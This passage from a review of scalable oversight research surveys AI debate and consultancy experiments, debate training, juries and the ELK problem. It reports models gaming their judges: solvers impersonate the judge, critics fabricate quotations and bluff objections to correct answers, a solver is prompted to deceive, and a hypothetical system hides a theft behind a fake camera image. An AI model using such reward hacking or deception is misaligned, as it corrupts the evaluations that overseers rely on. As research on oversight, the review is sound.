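These effects are large, but a judge who can't see the text mostly needs someone to find the right passage. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can read the passage too. Khan and colleagues also tried a few tasks with nothing hidden, and debate did no better than letting the judge answer alone. However, the judge in those trials was the same model as the debaters, so it had no disadvantage for debate to overcome.

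### Judges who see everything but are less able

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on nine tasks, including mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. Debate still beat consultancy, but by less than in the hidden-text experiments. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not reliably beat the judge's unaided answer. It sometimes made the judge less accurate, particularly if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for language models, which have had far more practice answering questions directly.

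Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, repeated this design with models of varying capability on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did no better or worse, as expected when one debater's gain is the other's loss. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge can withstand very persuasive debaters. But a more capable judge probably also knows more of the answers beforehand, and the design assumes that the debaters try to defeat each other.

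The same study compared debate with three other contests between an overseer and a stronger system: the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. It measured the gap in strength between the two sides in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A player 400 points ahead should score about 91% of the available points. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success at a given gap, but in every contest the overseer's chance fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

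Engels and colleagues studied nested oversight, where each system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller gaps in strength between systems make each stage safer but require more stages, any of which can fail.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps. In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution to a problem and defends it. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which leaves out the critic.

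They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output for a new one. They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which penalises a judge that favours one verdict. For each of the two verdicts,

F1 = 2 × (times the judge gave it correctly) / (times the judge gave it + times it was correct),

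and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The evaluator of the bluffing model accepted 54 of its 60 right answers and 28 of its 40 wrong ones. It therefore rejected 18 answers, 12 of them wrong:

accepting: 2 × 54 / (82 + 60) ≈ 0.76

rejecting: 2 × 12 / (18 + 40) ≈ 0.41

The macro-F1 is about 0.59. An evaluator that accepted every answer would be right 60% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because it would never catch a wrong answer.

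| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater, judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in points (95% interval) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%, 100% |
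| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%, 53% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. Debate clearly helped on three pairings. On the other two, the study could have detected a gain of roughly 3 to 5 points, so it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

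Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's objection rather than just summarise it. In the successful pairings, the judge's score rose to within 3 points of the critic's. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was little or no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic.

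In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. The usual case for oversight starts from the observation that checking is easier than solving, but this was not enough to ensure that debate helped, because the judge could check solutions too.

A post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives an example of each outcome. One problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program only ruled out totals below *n*. The weaker model, judging alone, tried the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and suggested testing three nodes with a total of 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5. The judge worked this out for itself and rejected the program.

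In the other example, a program failed when its input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program didn't contain. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence, without looking at the relevant lines of code.

A judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as one that read the whole debate, including the rebuttals. On the successful pairings, the two gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Labelling answers with a single critique would therefore take much less computation than using full debates. The result is weaker evidence about training, where later rounds might change what debaters learn to argue.

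How much debate helped also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge did better without a critic and about as well with one. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure. Replacing the judge with a model as strong as the debaters cut the gain to 3.3 points for the same reason. Using a second consultant instead of the critic didn't give the same benefit, so the gain on the code problems wasn't simply due to more computation.

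In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a reader worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it gives a higher score to a judge that divides its verdicts evenly. The worry has some basis. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.49, and one that accepts 90% at random scores 0.44. The reply was that plain accuracy has the opposite bias. In consultancy, Opus 4.5 agreed with the proposer every time, which gave it 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

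The judges also became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which is a stronger reason to believe the gain. When the judge in the larger Qwen pairing saw the critic's opening statement as well as the solution, its acceptance rate fell by 35 percentage points for wrong solutions and rose by about 2 points for right ones. Opus 4.5's acceptance rate rose by 33 points for right solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones. A judge that had only become more or less trusting would not show such a difference.

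The explanation is less certain than the gains. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the data can't show which condition matters. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so capability might explain the gains instead. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to separate these possibilities.

### People judging unfamiliar facts

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 human judgements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an argument about them and chose again. They were told not to look anything up. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, of at most 100 words per turn.

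One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. According to the true one, the United States banned such flights and so constrained an existing market. According to the false one, it paid for exploratory research and then decided that the idea wasn't viable. The honest debater could point to Concorde, which was carrying passengers by 1976. The other had to argue that nobody can ban something that doesn't work yet. (The false statement is uncomfortably close to the truth, since Congress did fund an American supersonic airliner and cancelled it in 1971. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.)

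Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But consultancy increased their confidence more, by 16 points on a 100-point scale compared with 10 for debate.

The percentages rest on fairly few people. Of the 92 who read a debate about the statement they were judging, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. If debates had no effect on accuracy, switches in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.3% of the time. Carro and colleagues ran many tests, which makes it more likely that at least one will look impressive by chance. After they adjusted for this, the p-value was 0.028, so the improvement is still unlikely to be luck.

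The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. The debate group's final accuracy was about 9 points higher, with a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 24. The groups' changes in accuracy differ by about 19 points, with an interval of 2 to 36 before any adjustment for multiple tests. But the debate group started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. Its final accuracy of 57.6%, among 92 people, is also not clearly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

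Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it. The paper concludes that the benefit seems to carry over to related questions, since accuracy on the debated statements was similar, at 57.6%. But the improvement was not statistically significant, and the interval for the difference between the two kinds of debate runs from −15 to 13 points, so the data are compatible with either full transfer or none.

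Accuracy rose for some AI judges after a debate and fell for others. Without special instructions, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the researchers also wrote a true or false belief about the general topic into each judge's prompt. With these beliefs, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not three other leading models. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was true and less accurate when it was false.

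The paper's title is somewhat too strong, because several AI judges corrected themselves. The experiment with assigned beliefs is also hard to interpret. The judge's instructions were to answer from the assigned perspective but to change its mind for sufficiently good reasons, so a judge that kept its false belief may only have been playing its assigned role.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had studied people with stronger opinions, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They also divided judges by their initial beliefs. Debate improved human judgement in both studies, but by more in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where people were less accurate to begin with. This may be because weak opinions are easier to correct, but the studies differed in other ways. For instance, Carro and colleagues showed each participant only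 one debate, so that no debate could influence the participant's verdict on another.

The two studies' results differ more for AI judges. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and those with an assigned persona did better than human judges. In the later study, Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with debate than with consultancy, and AI judges with assigned beliefs were close to human judges in accuracy.

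### Several judges

If judges make different mistakes, a group should do better than one person. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before reading the debate and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest accuracy in the experiments with people.

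The researchers formed these groups afterwards from judgements they had already collected, so the result isn't an independent confirmation that debate works. Weighting by confidence led to a net gain of only two correct groups out of 72. The benefit of majority voting is about what probability theory predicts. If three people are each right 57.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 61% of the time.

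Discussion did not help. When people talked in groups for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed the question with two AI models improved by about 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

Before discussion, more confident people were somewhat more likely to be right. Of everyone who had read a debate about the statement they were judging, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those who put their confidence at 75 or more. Developers could use only the confident verdicts as rewards, but raising the threshold to 85 would add just one more point of accuracy and leave only 28% of the verdicts. A debater might also learn to make people confident in falsehoods.

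Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three, and requiring copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority tended to give way to the majority, and they abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In seven-member panels of different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But those judges also had different assigned personas, so the improvement might not come from using different models.

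### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

In many of these studies, debate's advantage over consultancy depends on the usual practice of assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge picks the right answer to 70 of them after a debate. If experimenters assign the consultant's position, a judge who always sides with the consultant gets 50 right, 20 fewer than with debate. If the consultant argues for its own answer instead, that judge gets 80 right, 10 more than with debate.

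Fabien Roger proposed the second arrangement, open consultancy, in 2024. It is closer to ordinary use, in which a model gives the answer it has chosen. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did somewhat worse than open consultancy, even when they scored debates by the answer the stronger model would have chosen. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use debate only to get more right answers from today's models.

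Assigned consultancy is still useful because it shows what happens when the adviser tries to mislead. Open consultancy may look good only because current models usually choose to argue for the truth, and training might change that. One commenter on Kenton and colleagues' paper suggested training a consultant to be convincing, with a very small extra reward for bad answers. The consultant would keep arguing for the truth only if the truth were easier to defend before that judge, and if it switched to falsehoods, its earlier honesty would have been luck.

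The same commenter described a cheaper version. A model writes eight arguments for each of two answers, and the experimenters submit whichever argument the judge finds most convincing. This directly tests whether the most convincing arguments tend to support the correct answer, but it assumes that the consultant can predict the judge perfectly, which no current model can do.

The dispute affects the two largest recent studies differently. Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant each side equally often, so people who always trusted the consultant would be right 50% of the time. The consultancy result was close to that, at 48.8%, with people switching answers in both directions. This shows that they couldn't tell a good consultant from a bad one, but consultancy could hardly have improved their accuracy unless they could. The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% doesn't depend on the comparison with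 consultancy, since it measures the same people before and after a debate.

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy and let their critic agree with the proposer, so forcing the consultant to defend falsehoods can't explain their gains of 7 to 16 points. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object more generally that experiments designed around debate don't carry over to other methods of oversight.

### Why the results disagree

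Debate seems to help when it gives the judge information it lacked, such as a quotation from a story the judge can't see or an input that makes a correct-looking program fail. People who had never read about exascale computers could learn something from debaters who had. AI judges that already knew the facts gained little from hearing them again, and a stronger judge gained less from the same critic because it could find more of the errors on its own.

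This explains more of the evidence than the size of the ability gap does. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap is neither very small nor very large, which fits the results for AI judges. But the human judges in their experiment improved, even though they probably had the widest gap of all. A very weak AI judge may fail because it can't use what the critic tells it, as in the example of the program that failed at zero.

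The judge also has to be able to use the information, and how much debate that takes may depend on the task. One remark was enough to direct a judge to a faulty line of code it could see. When the text was hidden, one or two turns of debate didn't help human judges, but longer debates with questions did, perhaps because the judges had to piece the evidence together from quotations. This is only a plausible reading, because neither study varied only the length of the debates.

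Pilot debates about mathematics failed for a different reason. Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, so a valid objection to a step didn't settle whether the answer was right. They suggest grading the steps separately.

The results also depend heavily on how well the dishonest side argues. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project meant to have people with no programming experience judge arguments about what a piece of code would output. The team dropped it after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers to easy questions. Carro and colleagues had to require each debater to argue consistently for one position, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same one.

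Participants in Carro and colleagues' experiment couldn't check any of the facts they read, so they must have relied on which side sounded more plausible. If current models lie badly, plausibility is a good guide, and some of debate's measured benefit may disappear when models lie well. All of these experiments used free-form debate, without the rules that theorists designed to stop a skilled liar from hiding a flaw. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this format.

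## Training models to win debates, and how judges are exploited

The debaters in those experiments did not learn from the verdicts, so if a judge favoured long arguments, a debater benefited only when it happened to write one. Training models to win debates is a harder test because they can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call judge hacking.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported an early success. They trained models to debate copies of themselves about long texts. Language models that judged these debates answered questions more accurately when the debaters had trained to win. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain. But the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, and half of these answers were wrong, so the experiment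 couldn't show whether training on debates makes a model choose right answers itself.

### A solver and a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that question in their 2026 experiment, in which a small Gemini model judged a larger one. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, and the judge never changed during training. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure results, except in one comparison. They tried four kinds of training:

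- Single player: the policy writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- Critique: a critic argues against the solution before the judge decides.
- Rebuttal: the solver also replies to the critic before the judge decides.
- Known answers: a program checks the final answer, with no judge. This gives an approximate ceiling.

The same policy plays both solver and critic, with different instructions. In either role, it can reason privately before writing anything the judge or the opponent sees. The solver's reward is the fraction *r* of the judge's eight votes that accept the solution, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. The critic so earns more when the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one.

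To detect judge hacking, the researchers tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. The formula is

(*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)),

where *TP* and *FN* count the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* count the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. The evaluator of the bluffing model accepted 54 of 60 right answers and 28 of 40 wrong ones, so its correlation is

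(54 × 12 − 28 × 6) / √(82 × 60 × 40 × 18) ≈ 0.26.

### What happened without an opponent

In single-player training, the reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's correlation with the truth declined steadily. By 30% through training, about 90% of the solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or the absent critic, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

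In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time, during the day. The secretary always types the top letter and has typed letter 8 before lunch. The task is to count the possible orders in which the remaining letters are typed after lunch. The solver answered 128, because it assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and is typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or may type some older letters before it arrives. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total is 704. The solver padded its answer with comments such as "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The judge repeated the faulty argument step by step and accepted it.

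The researchers also trained on only a fifth of the problems. Skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them. They suggest that the judge may make the same exploitable errors on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a policy to mislead it on all of them.

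### What the critic changed

With a critic, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. That peak was about two percentage points above the result of single-player training, which is 45% of the gap between single-player training and training on known answers.

The researchers consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there. Debate took longer to reach its peak because only half of each batch trained the policy as a solver, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

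The 45% figure is uncertain because it comes from only three single-player runs, four debate runs and one run with known answers. The 95% interval for the run with known answers starts at 75.9%. If that were the true ceiling, the same improvement would be about two thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

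Some critiques worked as debate's inventors had hoped. In one problem, the solver looked for the smallest value of an expression by assuming that a cubic equation had three positive solutions. In under 100 words, the critic pointed out that the equation had only one real solution at the value the solver had used. The judge then ruled against the solver.

But critics also learned to object to correct solutions. Their standard instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm a solution if they found nothing wrong with it. They often confirmed solutions early in training but hardly ever did later, because objecting earned more reward. Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution 95% of the time when the critic agrees, and 80% when the critic complains about ambiguous wording. The critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the solution, so it earns 0.05 on average by agreeing and 0.20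 by complaining. Critics behaved the same way under a second version of the instructions, which told them to argue against the solution.

### Keeping the game balanced

Debate training failed without a word limit. The critic wrote longer and longer objections, and since the judge favoured long texts, the critic soon won on almost every problem. The solver then learns very little, because a right answer gets almost as little reward as a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

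Critiques and rebuttals were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty each time they went over. These limits kept the game balanced, although critics with 150 words became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle flaw in a long proof, so limits that protect the judge from bluster may also cause the judge to miss such flaws.

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Single-player training now led to faster hacking. A critique helped, and a rebuttal helped more, bringing the solver's accuracy close to what a critique had achieved with the normal judge. (With the normal judge, preliminary runs found no benefit from a rebuttal.)

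Neither player had learned to argue honestly. Critics made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals. The solver responded with capitals and accusations of its own. The rebuttal round evidently still helped the judge, which paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal than after a critique alone.

Critics bluffed partly because honest persuasion was hard to learn. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the solver fixed and trained the critic using known answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. So it could often tell which solutions were wrong, but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic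 to learn from, or too hard to change. Without training any models, Elasky and colleagues also found that a better critic helped only if the judge acted on its objections.

### Instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers, hide the error and deceive the judge. At first it obeyed, but sometimes clumsily, writing things like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, its peak accuracy was close to that of a solver with normal instructions. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

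This happened with and without a critic, so it mostly shows that rewards can override a prompt. Debate still reached a higher peak and kept the judge more reliable. In a harder version, with the weakened judge, the researchers told both players to mislead. The solver again learned to ignore its instructions. But the critic kept inventing errors, because its reward favoured rejection whether or not the solution was right, and the judge kept accepting its claims.

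The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model can easily stop following a prompt that conflicts with the reward. The experiment didn't test a model that had learned to mislead people in earlier training, which might not give up the habit so easily. It also didn't test a model that could recognise when it was being trained, which might behave well only during training.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

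A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a similar design but a different outcome. As Kenton and colleagues summarise it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes agreed with a solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

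It may seem odd that a solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose that the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, these rates fall to 40% and 10%. If 80% of solutions are right, the share of correct verdicts drops from

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 50%.

But a right solution still earns 0.3 more than a wrong one on average, so the solver's incentive to be right is unchanged. The same reasoning could explain why the solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiment improved even when the critic was lying to a weak judge.

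This is reassuring only if developers discard the verdicts and the critic after training. They couldn't use such a judge to decide whether to trust a particular answer. Since one model plays both roles, the model they want to use would also have been trained to make convincing false accusations.

Several differences in design could explain why the judge held up in one experiment and not in the other. Wells and colleagues used a smaller policy and easier problems, most of which the policy could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited the policy's private reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. The limit might also have made real flaws harder for the critic to find and bluffing more attractive. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and strict word limits on critiques. The critic having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because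 Kenton and colleagues' critic also spoke last in the version without a rebuttal. Nobody has varied these features one at a time.

### Does the critic need training?

To study the effects of training more cheaply, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-*n* selection in place of reinforcement learning. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500. A weaker model scored the resulting debates.

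With a fixed pool of *N* solutions, the chance that best-of-*n* picks the one ranked *i* from the bottom is

(*i*/*N*)^*n* − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, best-of-*n* sampling picks the top-scoring solution 18% of the time and one of the top five 65% of the time. Raising *n* imitates stronger training, and the researchers can raise it separately for the solver and the critic. For the critic, they reverse the ranking, so that the most damaging critique is the most likely choice.

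The experiments used 28 questions from collections of programming problems, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the solver win more often but give fewer correct answers. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Letting the solver write longer reasoning, without a debate, worked less well than debate on the programming problems and puzzles but better on the proofs.

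Selecting the best of ten critiques instead of using the first made almost no difference. If this held for real training, developers could avoid much of the work of balancing two players, because an untrained critic would be enough. But the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from better critiques, and the researchers suspect a benefit might appear once a solver has learned to beat an untrained critic.

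Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs suggest the opposite. With critics that didn't learn, debate did no better than single-player training, and sometimes worse. One possible reason is that best-of-*n* selects separately for each question and can choose only among answers the model already gives, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually teach a policy a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. An untrained critic might catch the occasional trick in a pool of 50 solutions but fail against a policy that has practised one for thousands of steps. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't reproduce this kind of learning. It also had to turn off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before they found a real flaw, and by then the judge distrusted them.

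It isn't clear that the critic helps by exposing flaws. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* returns to the setting of the 2018 experiment, in which programs show a classifier parts of a picture. As a consultant without an opponent became more capable, a judge that didn't learn grew less accurate, while its accuracy held steady under debate. But debate barely did better than combining the same judge's verdicts on many random selections from the picture. The opponent seemed mainly to limit how much the judge could be exploited, which would explain the stability in Kenton and colleagues' experiment without the theory about PSPACE. When the judges were trained too, debate was only about as effective as consultancy.

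### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play prover-estimator debate, in which one player splits a claim into sub-claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They used small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human who judges the last sub-claim.

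They trained the estimator to reduce the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. If it assigns 80% to a true sub-claim, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Assigning 50% every time gives 0.25. They trained the prover to find sub-claims on which the estimator was wrong, and updated it once for every five updates of the estimator.

Neither player learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy moved around 60% without a clear trend. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, its estimates stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage. The prover's average reward remained negative or close to zero, and its behaviour hardly moved from that of the original model. Guan and Hou match these results to four assumptions behind the theory:

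| The theory assumes | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives well-calibrated probabilities | Its errors fluctuated without consistent improvement |
| Claims split into stable sub-claims | Sub-claims drifted away from the claims they should have supported |
| Each player adapts to the other | The prover barely changed |
| The final judge is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

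Guan and Hou conclude that models may be unable to learn a game even when honesty is its best strategy. The warning is fair, since the theorem proves only that good strategies exist. But they also describe the failures as structural and not a matter of scale, which their evidence doesn't establish. Their prover hardly changed, so the experiments can't show where the incentives would have led it. The theorem also requires the estimator to have much more computation than the prover, but they started both from the same small model. The debates were too shallow to test obfuscated arguments, and training the largest model for 120 steps took four days. Guan and Hou say that the results don't refute the method, and they suggest making the final judge reliable and training the estimator separately before the two players compete.

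### Errors that every judge makes

Better debate rules can't help if the human judge believes something false. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute asks how to protect a debate against such errors when nobody knows where they are. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions. One debater, Alice, defends a statement, and the other, Bob, may change people's answers to up to that fraction of questions however he likes. If the debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors.

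In the earlier debate about whether a majority of 99 papers support an assumption, an ε of 5% of the papers lets Bob change the verdict on four of them. If 66 papers support the assumption, Bob can reduce the count to 62, and Alice still has her majority. If only 52 do, he can reduce it to 48, and Alice loses even though her claim is true.

The rule depends heavily on which questions the 5% refers to. Suppose people are right about 99% of a million ordinary questions, and so wrong about 10,000. If trained debaters steer every debate towards the same 1,000 questions, people might be wrong about all 1,000, and the 99% would still be accurate. Developers can see which questions the debaters put to people, but they would then have to assume that people make few errors on those questions, which is a stronger assumption because debaters gain by finding questions that people get wrong. *Automated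 Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do research, training pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Bob's list of questions would also be far too long to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question as it comes up. The judge can test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy has to anticipate a great deal before the debate begins, and Irving doesn't yet have a way around this.

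Discussing the proposal, Wei Dai objected that nobody can measure ε on questions without known answers, and that even a tiny ε might be too much. If the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could rewrite every one of them. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes estimate people's error rate. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it slightly, though he admitted that this wasn't an amazing option. It gives developers about as much protection as they can have while the system still makes progress, which may be less than they need.

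### Would a jury help?

Another possibility is to use several judges. Voudouris and colleagues, in a 2026 paper cited by Carro and colleagues, show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They call for urgent work on judge hacking and argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce it.

A jury helps less when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose that each judge is right 80% of the time and the majority decides. In the middle column below, all the judges fall for the same falsehood on 10% of questions and make independent mistakes on 11% of the rest, so each judge is still right 80% of the time.

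| Judges | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% | 80% |

In the middle column, no number of judges can raise accuracy above 90%. Other sources express the limit through the average correlation ρ between two judges' errors. According to *SLMJury* (2026), the variance of the error of a panel of *K* judges, each wrong with probability *e*, is proportional to

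*e*(1 − *e*) · [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*.

A panel of *K* judges with correlation ρ between them is therefore worth about *K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9/5 = 1.8. This number approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows, so *RoPoLL* (2026) recommends stopping at about three judges for correlations between 0.3 and 0.5.

Training makes shared errors more important. Suppose that one trick fools three of nine judges and another fools all nine. If the reward is the share of votes, the first earns 0.33 and the second earns 1. If the reward depends on the majority, the first earns nothing. Either way, the policy learns to use the second trick, and the 10% of questions on which every judge is wrong in the example could become a much larger share. A jury still reduces or removes the reward for tricks that fool only a few of its members, which helps if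 most tricks are of that kind. The eight votes in Kenton and colleagues' experiment make the reward less noisy but don't provide this protection, because they all come from one model and share its weaknesses.

The jury therefore needs judges with different weaknesses, and AI models may not differ enough. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that correlated errors severely limit panels of several models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that combining models from different families doesn't by itself make their errors independent when the models share a prompt.

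## Answers that no evaluator can check

Human evaluators cannot check the answer to a question that none of them could answer, even with help. The AI system may still have worked out the answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how developers could train a system to report what it has worked out when nobody can check the report. Researchers call this problem ELK, after the paper's title.

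### The diamond in the vault

In the paper's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main part is a predictor, a model that takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for a plan whose video they will like. Most plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and put up a screen showing a picture of the diamond still in the room. People would rate that video highly.

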